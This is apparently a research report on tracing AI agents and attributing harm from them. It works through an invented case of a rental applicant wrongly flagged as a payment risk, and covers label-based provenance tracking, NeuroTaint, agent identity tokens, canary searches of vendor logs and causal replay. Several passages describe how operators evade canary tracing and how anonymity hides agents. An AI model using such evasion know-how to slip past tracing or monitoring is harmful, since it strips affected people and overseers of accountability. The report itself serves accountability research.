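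Records are harder to join to one person when a model reads several people's information at once. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), nobody yet has a reliable way to tell which parts of a model's input shaped its output, so the only safe assumption is that the output needs every label from the input. Suppose an agent reads all 40 applications in one session and then sends each applicant a short acknowledgement. Each message gets 40 labels, which makes 1,600 links between messages and people. Only the 40 links between a message and its recipient are useful, or 2.5% of the total. If the agent saves a summary of the session, every later session that reads it also gets all 40 labels.

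Files can spread labels in the same way. *Flowsh* (2026), a command-line system for agents, stores labels with files so that the labels persist between sessions. But it gives each file one label for all its contents, so an agent that opened a shared file of notes to read about one applicant would pick up the labels of everyone in it. Flowsh can also add the label of a file that a program opened but never read.

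*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations that varied the number of agents, their types and the connections between them. Some designs reduced the spread of labels, but design alone could not fully prevent the loss of usefulness.

An operator can still avoid some of the problem. FIDES can keep a tool's result in a variable, which the agent can pass to another tool without the model reading the contents and picking up their labels. The letting agency could have its agent score each application in a separate context, so that each score has only one applicant's labels, and let ordinary software sort the scores. The final order would still depend on all 40 people, so it would be correct for it to have all their labels.

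*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests three research directions. Labels could show how much information an output contains about each input, instead of just being present or absent. Researchers could remove or change an input and measure the effect on the agent's actions. Or they could examine the model's internal workings to see which inputs it used.

### A test of tracing after the run

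Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, tried a version of the second approach. Their program, NeuroTaint, examines an agent's trace after a run and checks whether information from an untrusted source influenced a sensitive action, such as sending an email. It works in three stages:

1. It saves labels alongside the agent's memories, so that a later session can recover them.
2. When the agent takes a sensitive action, it looks for the source's content in what the agent sent. It checks for exact copies, partial overlap and similar meaning.
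3. If it finds none, it asks a language model whether the agent would have acted the same way with neutral text in place of the source.

The researchers tested it on 400 scenarios, and in half of them the source was meant to influence the action.

| | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Real connections found, out of 200 | 187 | 108 |
| False alarms, out of 200 | 16 | 106 |
| Precision | 92.1% | 50.5% |
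| Recall | 93.5% | 54.0% |

This comparison favours NeuroTaint because the researchers built the scenarios around the kinds of connection it looks for, while FIDES is meant to stop unsafe actions as they happen. NeuroTaint's result is still encouraging for cases like Ana's because some scenarios involved memories that the agent reused in a later session.

Ten of the method's 13 misses happened where repeated rewording or a delay in memory had weakened the resemblance between the source and the action. With Mem0, a widely used memory system, the method found 7 of 10 connections. A two-word note made from a long court record would be hard for the text comparison to match, although the third stage might still catch it.

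The false-alarm rate was 8%, which is again a problem when real connections are rare. If 1 source in 100 had influenced a given action, only about 11% of the connections flagged at those error rates would be real. Many of the false alarms came from scenarios designed to be misleading, so the rate in ordinary logs may be lower. NeuroTaint also traces sources to actions, not to people. To use it for Ana, an investigator would have to treat each applicant's file as a separate source and trace the judgment as well.

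### People whom the record never names

An agent may describe someone without giving any identifier. If the log of E3 recorded only that the agent had moved "the nurse who recently came from Seville" down the list, an investigator would have to work out who the nurse was.

Lermen and colleagues show that language models can sometimes identify a person from posts stripped of direct identifiers. They studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their professional profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from a summary of each user's posts. An agent with web search then identified 67% of the users, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each search cost between $1 and $4. These users were probably easier to identify than most, because people who link to their professional profiles have little reason to hide who they are.

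Records are much easier to match when they contain more detail. In another test, the researchers matched Reddit users' film discussions in one community with their discussions in others. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A single remark in an agent's log will therefore rarely identify anyone unless the investigator already has a short list of candidates.

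They also estimated that if only 1 profile in 10,000 had a true match, their method could keep its precision at 90% by answering only at very high confidence, but its recall would fall to about 9%. In Ana's case, a matcher this strict would avoid most false links but could miss nine-tenths of the events that concerned her. The same technique can also expose people who meant to stay anonymous, which is one of the privacy risks of building an index.

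An agent can affect people as members of a group without considering them individually. Suppose it saves a rule that lowers the ranking of applicants with less than a year's rental history. The operator could keep the rule, the dates when it was in use and the applicants' details as they stood at the time. An investigator could rerun the rule on those details to find out whom it covered. Tagging the rule with names would not work, because the rule will affect people who have not yet applied.

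An agent's decisions may not follow a written rule that an investigator could run. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report from a workshop of 30 experts, gives the example of a financial agent that optimizes for efficiency and ends up treating wealthy and vulnerable customers differently, without anyone intending it. Finding this kind of effect requires comparing outcomes across many customers. The comparison could show that a group did worse, but not necessarily that a particular member would have done better otherwise.

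### Memory shared between users

Many agents keep one memory for several users, so information about one person can affect how the agent treats another. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a research group whose agent saves one scientist's preferred methods in a shared guide. When a colleague asks what the group is working on, the agent summarises the guide and reveals the scientist's unpublished plans.

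A memory system may also search all users' entries together and return one that belongs to someone else. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports experiments with invented users in which any one of three measures could block such a leak. The operator can store each user's memories separately, filter the search by owner, or check who owns the results before the model reads them.

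These measures protect the agent's users, but Ana isn't one. The letting agency owns the note about her, and its staff are entitled to retrieve it. A search of the memory for entries Ana owns would find nothing. An index for affected people therefore needs to record who owns each entry, whom it concerns, and which sessions read it.

Some systems share memory on purpose. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) presents ShareMem, which separates experiences that could help other users from one user's own preferences. The paper calls for consent and safeguards before anyone uses such a system. Even so, a general lesson can come from one person's case. After E2, the agent might save "check court records when the rental history is short" as a shared lesson. The lesson doesn't mention Ana, but it could lead to the same mistake with another applicant. An investigator would need to know where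 the lesson came from to connect the two cases.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, warns that mistakes in shared memory can spread faster than checks on individual agents can catch them, because each agent trusts the shared store. It also describes ways to move memories between different vendors' models along with a record of their origin. If the letting agency switched vendors, such a record could keep the note connected to E1.

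### What gets lost between companies

The information that harmed Ana passed through five handovers. It went from the court database to her file, then to the agent's memory, a sub-agent, the partner's agent, and finally the deposit demand. An investigator can trace the whole path only if the link at every handover survives. If each link has a 90% chance of surviving, independently of the others, the whole chain has a 59% chance (0.9⁵).

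| Chance that each handover keeps its link | Chance that all five links survive |
|---|---|
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 95% | 77% |
| 99% | 95% |

If each of five links has a 90% chance of surviving its handover, an average of 4.5 survive, but all five survive only 59% of the time. An operator who reported only the average would hide how often the chain was broken.

The losses may not be independent. The chain could survive up to 90% of the time if the same fault tended to break all five links together, but only half the time if the faults never coincided.

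A missing link near the start of the chain can change who seems responsible. In an example from Nian and colleagues, one agent delegates a task to a second, which uses an outside add-on to fetch sensitive data. If the log includes only the second agent's request, a reader can't tell from it that the first agent began the task. In Ana's case, losing the link between the sub-agent and the partner's agent would make the risk note look like the partner's own work.

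None of these tests measures how well a method can start with one person and recover every action that affected them across sessions, users and companies. Smith and colleagues tested pairs of records, Lermen and colleagues tested online profiles, and Cai and colleagues tested connections within prepared scenarios. Errors would compound across stages. If a matcher found 95% of the starting records and a tracer then found 93.5% of what followed from them, the combined recall would be about 89%, before any loss between companies. Researchers could test the full task by hiding a known history like Ana's in a large set of artificial logs and measuring how much of it each method recovered.

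Companies can sometimes repair a broken link by comparing their records, but somebody first has to know which companies to ask. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations through shared credentials and an outside account. If the letting agency's log showed a message with Ana's email address and the words "payment risk" at 14:02, and the partner's log showed a message with the same address and words arriving a second later, the two entries would almost certainly refer to the same message.

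## How can an outsider find out whose agent it was?

Suppose Ana now gets a phone call about "her" court judgment from an AI voice that gives no company name. She knows the time of the call, the number on her screen and what the voice said. The model vendor knows which account paid for the session that produced those words, but not that they reached Ana by phone. As Chocron and colleagues point out, a complaint from Ana would not help the vendor find that session among all those running at the time.

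Investigators can sometimes get around this with phone records, payment trails and court orders. Chocron and colleagues accept that these methods work for individual incidents, but object that each incident needs its own investigation across several companies, and that agents can cause incidents faster than people can investigate them. The two main alternatives are to have agents carry identification before anything goes wrong, or to trace an agent afterwards through the vendor's logs.

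### Identifying agents in advance

Chan and colleagues propose identity binding, in which someone confirms the identity of a person or company, then links that identity to an agent or its actions. The link need not be public. They compare it to a car's licence plate, which connects the car to a driver through a registry.

They also propose agent IDs, which are unique identifiers for individual agent instances. An ID can point to further information, such as a certificate stating which tools the agent may use. If an agent creates sub-agents, an ID could connect their actions to the original agent. This would have helped in E4, where a sub-agent sent Ana's note to the partner agency. Existing identifiers are more limited, because a login token works for only one service and an internet address can change or be shared by several users.

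A delegation token adds proof that somebody authorised the agent. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, build theirs on OpenID Connect, an existing system that lets people use one account to log in to many websites. If the letting agency had used it, E4 would have gone like this:

1. An employee logs in with an identity provider, which issues a signed token containing information about the employee.
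2. The employee registers the agent, which gets a token of its own with a unique identifier and perhaps a description of its abilities and limits.
3. The employee signs a third token, the delegation token. It refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do and when the permission expires.
4. The agent presents the tokens to the partner agency, which checks them with the identity provider before it accepts the note.

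According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), agents often act through a user's own login or browser, so the service at the other end cannot tell the agent from the user. The paper proposes an access token that identifies both. The partner would then have a record of whose agent sent the note and who had authorised it, which it might not have today.

Ana receives none of this information, only an email about a deposit. The tokens go to the partner agency because it deals with the agent directly. She would still have to ask the partner where the note came from, but it could now give her a reliable answer. For the phone call, she would need the phone network to show a verified identity or keep one on file. Chan and colleagues suggest tagging an agent's internet calls with the identity of the person controlling it.

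The tokens also cannot show that the note was true or that the employee had read it. An identity is only as reliable as the organisation that checked it. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices but often failed to check them. One study found that TRUSTe-certified websites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

### How far agents identify themselves in 2026

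| Method | What it reveals | To whom | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared name | The product, if the agent is honest | Every website it visits | Common, but easy to fake |
| Signed web request | The product, with proof | Websites that check the signature | One of 30 products in the 2025 index |
| Agent ID | One agent instance, with any linked certificates | Services that ask for it | Mostly proposals |
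| Identity binding | The person or company behind the agent | Anyone, or only authorised parties | Exists where services verify their account holders, as banks do |
| Delegation token | The user, the agent and its permissions | The service the agent is using | Proposals, with related schemes for payments |

Staufer and colleagues found that only one of 30 products, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests. Seven published a stable name and a range of internet addresses, which lets websites check the name. Six used names like those of the Chrome browser and connected from home or local addresses, so their visits looked like a person's. A signature from ChatGPT Agent proves that a request came from OpenAI's product, but OpenAI would still have to look up which customer was using it.

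Other companies have also built ways to recognise agents. Cloudflare handles traffic for many websites, and its *The age of agents* describes a directory of agents it recognises by their signatures. *Provable Authority* (2026) lists several schemes for agents that buy things. Google's scheme records the user's permission as a signed mandate tied to the details of the purchase, and Visa's lets merchants verify the agent. Standards are less settled. In October, the US standards agency NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a series on the subject.

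Agents currently have a reason not to identify themselves, because some websites refuse to serve them if they do. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, visited the 10,000 most popular websites with the same software under different names. When it called itself ChatGPT's web reader, 21% of sites refused it a page that they would have served to Chrome. The rate was between 18% and 28% across the AI names tested, 5.7% for an unknown bot, and 0.5% for Firefox.

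Proof of identity removed most of the penalty. When the researchers sent a real vendor's web reader, which websites can verify by its published address, the websites served it 77% of the pages they had refused to the researchers' imitation. The websites verified the vendor, not the user, which suggests that agents could get most of the benefit of identification without revealing whom they work for.

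Even a perfect tracing system might lead only to a company that does not know who is in charge of its agent. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, write that most organisations cannot say who is responsible when their AI systems cause harm. They add that large companies have more than 80 software identities for every human one, though these include many programs simpler than agents.

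### Tracing an agent after the event

Chocron and colleagues propose a method that needs no advance registration. An authorised body places a distinctive signal, which they call a canary, in something the agent will read, and the vendor then searches its logs for that signal. This body might be the police, a platform's abuse team or an internet infrastructure company, acting for the affected person. Ana could not make the request herself.

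For the phone call, a police fraud team might ring the number back and proceed as follows:

1. **Place the signal.** An officer talks to the agent, includes the signal in the conversation and notes the time.
2. **Ask the vendors.** The team sends the signal to each vendor taking part, with a narrow time window and a rule for what counts as a match.
3. **Search the logs.** Each vendor checks the sessions that were active in that window. The team does not see any of the unrelated sessions.
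4. **Return the result.** The vendor gets a ranked list of matching sessions and their accounts. It can warn, restrict or suspend an account itself, or pass the candidates to the team for further investigation or legal action.

If nobody can contact the agent, the team has to guess where it will go next. For example, the team could put the signal on a web page that the agent keeps revisiting and record when the agent reads it. A wrong guess produces no evidence, but it does not incriminate anyone either.

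The method assumes that a vendor hosts the model and keeps a log linking each call to an account. It also assumes that the signal reaches the model and that the team knows roughly when it arrives. The operator does not have to cooperate, but the vendor must search honestly and keep the request secret from the operator.

The simplest signal is an exact piece of text, such as a made-up reference number. A long random code is almost certain to be unique, so a match is strong evidence. But speech recognition might transcribe the code wrongly, or the agent might leave it out when summarising a page. Chocron and colleagues therefore also use signals based on meaning, such as the caller's mood, the topic and the way the caller talks. Combining these signals narrows the search, because many callers are angry but few also talk about a parking fine and keep apologising within the same minute.

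To build such a signal, the team starts with a list of features that occur naturally in this kind of conversation. It picks *k* of them at random and keeps the choice secret. The vendor reports a session if its software detects at least *m* of the *k*. With 30 features on the list and *k* = 5, there are 142,506 possible choices. With a lower *m*, the search finds the right session more often but also matches more unrelated sessions.

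### How well the search works

Chocron and colleagues tested the method on agents that hold conversations, read web pages or try to break into websites. The conversations were synthetic, the web pages came from a public archive, the websites were 15 practice targets built for the study, and no vendor searched its real logs.

When an exact code reached the model, the search always found it. Ordinary processing of web pages rarely removed codes in visible text. When another language model extracted the page's contents first, more than 60% of the codes still reached the model for each reported type of visible code.

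Signals based on meaning produced false matches. The last column below applies the measured rates to a window with 10,000 unrelated sessions.

| Test | Features required | Right session found | False match rate | False matches in 10,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 150 |
| Conversations | 6 of 9 | 79.0% | 0.20% | 20 |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% | 1,060 |
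| Web pages | 5 of 5 | 86.3% | 2.0% | 200 |
| Web pages | 6 of 7 | 76.7% | 0.23% | 23 |
| Break-in attempts | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 360 |

At most one match in each row is correct. An abuse team can manage a list of 20 or so, but it would be alarming if the vendor suspended every account on it or gave all the names to the police. A large vendor may also have many more sessions in the window. Chocron and colleagues write of millions of concurrent sessions, and with a million, even a 0.20% rate would produce 2,000 false matches.

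The officer could shorten the list by ringing again with a newly chosen set of features and having the vendor keep only accounts that match both times. At the rates in the first row, about two of the 10,000 would match twice by chance, while the right account would have about a 93% chance of doing so. These figures assume that the agent answers again and that the two results are independent. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because an account that handles many calls from angry people might well match twice.

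These rates have other limitations. The web pages and break-in sessions with signals were longer than those without, which may have made the signals easier to detect. The researchers did not correct for this. The false match rate for break-in attempts comes from only 150 sessions.

The researchers also tested the search against operators who knew the full list of possible features and tried to avoid being traced. With five features, the search still found 93.9% of the marked web pages and 71.4% of the break-in sessions, but only 19.2% of the conversations. Requiring four of nine features raised the share of conversations found to 47%. Avoiding the search also tended to make the agents worse at their tasks. The method is therefore much more reliable against careless operators than against determined phone fraudsters.

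The computing a search needs depends mainly on how many sessions were active in the window, not on the size of the vendor's archive. The time to search for exact codes grew in proportion to the number of sessions, and the researchers roughly halved it by searching the text in the form the model takes as input. They timed this only up to 13,000 sessions. Searching by meaning takes more computing because the vendor must run detection software on every session in the window. The approach looks affordable for an occasional serious case, but nobody has shown what thousands of requests a day would cost.

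### Where tracing fails

**The harm has already ended.** The method works only if the agent is still reading input. In Ana's original case, a regulator could reply to the deposit demand and trace the partner's agent, but Ana already knows who the partner is. The letting agency's agent finished its part when it sent the note, and nothing in the partner's email would lead the regulator to that agent.

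A vendor could in principle search for text the agent had read, such as an email from the affected person. In Chocron and colleagues' method, any long enough piece of the agent's input can serve as a signal if it is unique in the window, although they tested only text they had planted. This would work best with private messages, because other agents are less likely to have read them. After the attack on Scott Shambaugh, a search for his public comments might have turned up many agents whose users had only asked about the story.

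**The operator runs the model.** When a model runs on the operator's own machines, no vendor has logs to search. Chocron and colleagues exclude this case. Investigators would have to rely on phone records, website hosts and payments, as they would with a human suspect. An agent ID could still help, because an operator can register an agent wherever its model runs, but an operator with something to hide probably wouldn't.

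**Several companies are involved.** If an agent switches between vendors, the authority has to ask all of them, because any vendor it leaves out may have the only match. A single vendor might also see too few of the features to report a session. Even a correct match may lead to the wrong company. Staufer and colleagues report that HubSpot's agent builder supports only OpenAI's models. OpenAI's log might therefore show HubSpot's account, and HubSpot would have to search its own records to find the business that set up the agent. An account may also be stolen, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

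The search can fail because the vendor has already deleted its logs. OpenAI told Services Australia about the Medicare access after 83 days, and a vendor that kept logs for 60 days would have deleted the relevant ones by then. The time limit may be shorter for signals based on meaning, because one version of the search uses data from inside the model that a vendor would keep only briefly.

**The search could also expose an operator who has done nothing wrong.** A government could use it to find a journalist whose agent was asking awkward questions, or a company could use it to find a whistleblower. Chocron and colleagues want vendors to accept requests only from authorised parties with a legitimate reason, limit how many requests each party can make, and keep a record for auditors. These rules are sensible, but they only work if the vendor is willing and able to refuse requests. If a request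 is kept secret from the operator, the operator cannot challenge it, so someone else has to check that it is justified.

A police force might trace an agent that had defrauded hundreds of people, but it is unlikely to do so over one doubled deposit. So someone in Ana's position may have no authority willing to make the request, even if the technology works perfectly.

### Should operators be able to stay anonymous?

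The best argument for identifying every agent in advance is that it would cover much of what tracing misses. If the partner agency had stored an ID with the note in E4, it would not matter that the session was over or that the vendor had deleted its logs. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, wants agents to have digital IDs, and that the government has no unified system for identifying them. Chan and colleagues add that anonymity lets one person pose as many people, and that people may be more willing to deal with an agent if someone is accountable for it.

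The argument against identifying agents is that an agent's activities can reveal a great deal about its user, and that shared identifiers would let different services combine what they know about one person. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026), a digital identity specialist, gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. A record of visits to airline websites would show much less. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could also endanger people's safety and discourage whistleblowing. Flanagan still agrees that liability is perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents.

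A website often does not need to know whose agent is visiting. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that agents send a signed statement of which system they are and list the user as anonymous. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) goes further. In this design, an organisation called an anchor checks each operator, for example by confirming that it is a registered company, and issues a credential. The agent then proves to a website that it holds a valid credential from that anchor without showing which one. The website can limit how many requests each agent makes, but it cannot use the credential to recognise the same agent on another visit.

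Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that this rules out blocking or auditing a particular agent. The anchor knows all its customers, but the cryptography prevents even the anchor from working out which of them made a given request. If one of 5,000 approved agents harmed Ana, a court could obtain the list of operators but could not use the credential to find the right one. The website might still have an internet address, and a vendor might still have logs.

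Chan and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a trusted intermediary holds the operator's identity and reveals it when there is good reason. They compare this to internet providers, which can share customer information in response to a criminal investigation. Websites would see only an identifier, and if the agent used a different one for each site, the sites could not combine their records. The intermediary would have to protect a very sensitive database, and a hacker or an abusive government could do a lot of damage with it.

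The disagreement is partly about who the operator's identity should be hidden from. Rescorla and Barnes are mainly worried about websites that discriminate between agents, which an intermediary could also address. Their design also protects users from the intermediary, which matters most where people cannot trust the courts or the police. Standards bodies have not chosen between the two approaches. A July agenda from the IETF (2026) gave 40 minutes each to signed requests and anonymous credentials.

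Anonymity seems the better default for everyday uses such as reading public web pages, because the possible harm is small and a record of them would be revealing. It is less suitable when an agent sends information about somebody else, moves money or telephones strangers, because the people affected have not agreed to the risk and cannot complain to an operator they cannot find. Having an intermediary hold the operator's identity would work better for these uses, provided there were strict rules about who could ask for it.

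Before disclosing the operator's identity, a vendor or intermediary could forward Ana's complaint to the operator, which could correct the record and reply through the same channel. Most careless operators would probably prefer that to a court order. If the operator ignored her, she would have a stronger case for learning its name. Chan and colleagues leave open who should be able to request an identity and under what conditions. If only the police could, Ana would still have no way to get the operator's name herself.

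## Which actions caused the harm, and who contributed?

Suppose Ana has found both operators and obtained both agencies' traces. She can put E1 to E6 in order, but the order doesn't establish what caused the double deposit. The ranking in E3 came before the deposit demand in E5 but did not contribute to it. The note in E2 probably contributed, but the letting agency could blame the partner's rule of charging risky applicants double, and the partner could blame the note. Someone has to estimate what would have happened without the note, and what would have happened without the rule, to decide between them.

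### Measuring one party's contribution

Hu and colleagues define a party's causal contribution as:

Causal contribution = (probability of the harm, given everything that happened) − (probability of the harm without that party's relevant decisions)

The second probability is for a world in which the party still plays its role. For example, the letting agency would still send Ana's application to the partner, but without the note. Everything else stays the same as far as that makes sense.

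In the invented figures below, 0.1 is the chance that the partner would have asked Ana for a double deposit for some unrelated reason.

| False note | Double-deposit rule | Probability of a double deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 |
| No | Yes | 0.1 |
| Yes | No | 0.1 |
| No | No | 0.1 |

Each agency's contribution is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the two add up to 1.6. But the note and the rule together raised the probability by only 0.8. The subtraction counts their joint effect twice, because either agency alone could have prevented it. If each agency therefore paid Ana 80% of her loss, she would receive 160% of it.

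Shapley values, used earlier in this report to divide a risk score between its inputs, avoid the double counting. Whichever of the note and the rule comes first adds nothing, and the second adds 0.8. Averaging the two orders gives each agency 0.4, for the correct total of 0.8. The split is even only because neither had any effect without the other, so it does not mean that the two agencies were equally careless.

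Many parties can make a difference without doing anything wrong. The search provider's contribution is also 0.8, because the letting agency would have had no note to send without the provider's results. Hu and colleagues therefore set three conditions for turning contributions into shares of responsibility:

1. A party's share is proportional to its contribution if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Otherwise its share is zero.
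2. The shares of all the parties, plus a residual share for institutions, add up to 1.
3. A party that contributed to a harm it could have foreseen must have a share above zero.

The test of foresight is what a reasonably informed party in the same role should have expected, so an agency cannot escape responsibility by keeping poor records or skipping tests. The letting agency should have expected some applicants to share a name with someone in debt. The search provider probably had no reason to expect a customer to attach its results to a person's file without checking. The partner's position is more debatable because it acted on two words with no source.

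The residual share belongs to institutions that had the authority and capacity to close the gap, for example through standards, monitoring or compensation, and failed to do so. The three conditions don't determine its size, so somebody has to choose it on other grounds. For example, if both agencies could have foreseen the harm, their equal contributions give them equal shares, but those could be 50% each with no residual share or 30% each with a residual share of 40%.

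### When either of two mistakes was enough

Suppose a tenant-screening company had made the same mistake about Ana and sent the partner its own false note, and that either note was enough to trigger the rule. Removing the letting agency's note or the screening company's note alone would leave the probability of a double deposit at 0.9, so both contributions are zero.

| Case | Contribution of each party | Sum | Shapley value of each party |
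|---|---|---|---|
| One note and one rule, both needed | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Two notes, either one enough | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

Shapley values still give each company 0.4, because whichever note comes first adds 0.8 and the other adds nothing. But Hu and colleagues base responsibility on the contribution, so neither company gets a share. The partner's rule still contributes 0.8. If the partner could not have foreseen that both notes were wrong, its share is also zero, and all the responsibility goes to the institutional residue. If it could have foreseen this, the partner is the only company with a share, even though the notes misled it. The third condition does not prevent this, because it protects only contributions above zero.

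The result also depends on who counts as a party. Two different companies sent the notes, and each company's contribution was zero. If the letting agency had sent both, taking away its decisions would have removed both notes, and its contribution would have been 0.8.

Philosophers call this problem overdetermination. In *Causes and Explanations* (2005), Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed asking whether the harm would have depended on an event if certain other facts had been different. To test the letting agency's note, an investigator supposes that the screening company never sent one. The deposit demand then depends on the letting agency's note, so that note is an actual cause. By the same reasoning, the screening company's note is also a cause. The full definition restricts which facts the investigator may change, so that an event with no real connection to the harm does not count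 as a cause.

Halpern's 2015 revision lets investigators hold other facts fixed only as they actually were. Neither note alone is then a cause, but the two together are, and each note is part of that cause. Under either version, neither company can point to the other to deny contributing to the harm. American tort law generally reaches a similar result by treating each of two acts as a cause if either alone would have been enough to produce the harm.

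Halpern and Pearl's definition can also distinguish cases that the subtraction cannot. Suppose the partner's trace shows that its agent read the letting agency's note, demanded the double deposit and never opened the second note. The definition then identifies only the agency's note as a cause, provided the investigator's model of the case includes which notes the agent read. The simple contribution of each note is still zero, and Shapley values based only on the four probabilities would still split the effect equally between them.

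The definition does not measure how much each cause mattered. In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed a degree of responsibility, equal to 1 ÷ (1 + the smallest number of other changes needed before the harm depends on the event). Each of the two notes scores 1/2, because the harm depends on it only after the investigator removes the other note. In the original case, the note and the rule each score 1. Scores can add up to more than 1, so they cannot serve as shares of a bill either.

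### Running the events again

No log contains the probability that the partner would have doubled Ana's deposit anyway. Hu and colleagues describe their measure as a theoretical anchor, which investigators can approximate by replaying events or removing components. In a replay, software returns an agent to an earlier point, changes one thing and lets it continue. It usually does this several times because the model may respond differently each time.

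*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes five changes an investigator can make: have the model decide again, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history that the agent sees, or switch to another model. In E1, for instance, the letting agency could replace the search results with an empty list and count how often its agent still wrote "payment risk".

Making the model decide again at an early step also reruns every later step, so an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. Shah's method therefore picks the latest step where a new decision still clearly affects the outcome. It can also assign Shapley values to steps that cause harm only in combination. In an artificial test where two steps both had to go wrong, the method assigned them 0.44 and 0.45, and a third, irrelevant step about zero. The total was 0.909, against a true value of 0.91. These tests show that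 the arithmetic works when the causal structure is known, but they did not use failures from real agents.

A changed run might also succeed by luck. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) controls for this with a placebo, a replay that repeats the agent's original action. The study used a simulated online shop in which agents issue refunds, cancel orders and correct stock records. For each of 62 failed runs, 13 AI models read the full record and chose one step and one replacement action. The software restored the shop to its state before that step, made the replacement and let the original agent finish. It did this five times, then five more times with the original action, and subtracted the second success rate from the first.

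The placebo is important because the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time when the researchers replayed the original action at randomly chosen steps, with nothing corrected. Grok 4.7, the best model at diagnosing failures, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo, but the differences between the 13 models were too small to rank them reliably. Five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model.

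In one run, an agent handling a late delivery failed to send the customer a complete email. Nine models corrected the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five attempts. Three models had the agent look up an order at step 34, and it then succeeded in one to three of five attempts. A change at either step could make the run succeed, so a successful replay identifies a point where someone could have prevented the harm, though not necessarily the only one or the first.

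### What a replay may fail to restore

Even an unchanged replay can differ from the original. Shah explains that hosted models can give different answers to the same request even at their least random setting, partly because of how servers process requests in batches. Tool output can vary too. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports that 70 of 94 runs from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, replayed exactly. The others printed values that changed each time, such as random codes. The researchers dropped those runs because continuing from a different state would have measured a different sequence of events.

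Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, show how a faulty replay can look reliable. They saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools failed at random, then restored five copies of each. Each state's copies had identical digests and always behaved alike, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states omitted the position in the random number sequence, and restoring it removed every difference.

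The final result was the same in all 24 states, and the test used no language model, so the effect on a real agent's decisions is unknown. Still, an investigator who checked the copies only against each other would have missed the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want anyone who blames a failure on an agent's history to report how closely an unedited replay matches the original run.

A transcript also omits the leftover server copies of deleted text that Shah and Kathrotia describe. In the study they cite, rebuilding the copy resolved every failure. An investigator who replayed an affected run in a fresh session would therefore probably get the correct decision, and might wrongly conclude that the deleted text was harmless.

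The world outside the agent may have changed as well. By the time Ana complains, the court database entry may have been corrected, the vendor may have withdrawn the model, and somebody else may be living in the flat. The clean-up run in E6 has deleted the search results. An investigator also can't send the partner test applications without affecting its business, unless the partner supplies a copy of its system. Shah's method excludes real tools with side effects for this reason, and Canale and Soulis avoided the problem by simulating the shop.

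Editing what the agent sees does not undo what it has already done. If an investigator removed the note from the agent's memory after E3 but left Ana 19th in the ranking, the agent would no longer see the note but would still be using a ranking affected by the mistake. That combination would not have arisen if the mistake had never happened. Pakhomov and Nijkamp explain that such a test measures only the direct effect of what the agent sees. To measure the full effect of the judgment, the investigator has to start before E1.

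Damage inherited from earlier work can be substantial. In one cited study, coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each started from a correct copy of the software, but only 36.5% when they inherited the results of earlier work. The researchers traced 48% of the later failures to the inherited files.

Within these limits, Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend four kinds of edit, each of which suits a different question about Ana's note:

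| Edit | Version for Ana's case |
|---|---|
| Repair the history | Replace "payment risk" with a correct statement |
| Change the apparent source | Keep the words but label them as an unverified message from another company |
| Insert a placebo | Replace the note with an irrelevant one of the same length |
| Inject an error | Add the false note to another applicant's file |

The second edit could matter as much as the first. In one cited experiment, researchers kept a false claim's wording and changed only its apparent source. This raised the rate at which models openly corrected the claim by 23 to 93 percentage points. If the partner's agent ignored the note once it carried the right label, the fault would lie partly in how the two agencies passed on information.

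### Taking an agent out of the system

*Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of testing how much each agent in a team contributes. One of them is ablation, which means removing an agent and measuring what changes. In teams with a coordinator, ablation tends to assign most of the credit to the coordinator, because the team cannot work without it. Replacing an agent's model with a different one spread the credit more evenly in these teams.

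In Ana's case, these tests show different things. Removing either the sub-agent in E4 or the email service would keep the note from reaching the partner, but neither of them made up the risk. Replacing the model behind the letting agency's agent shows whether another agent with the same instructions would also have attached the judgment. If so, the more likely fault is the agency's failure to require a check.

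Removing one agent at a time found the most important agents about as well as methods that test many combinations, using 2.2 to 11.9 times less computation. This is useful for a developer who wants to improve a team. But the same method assigns zero contribution to each of the two false notes, because either one was enough to cause the harm. An investigator who suspects more than one sufficient cause therefore also needs to test removing the suspected causes together.

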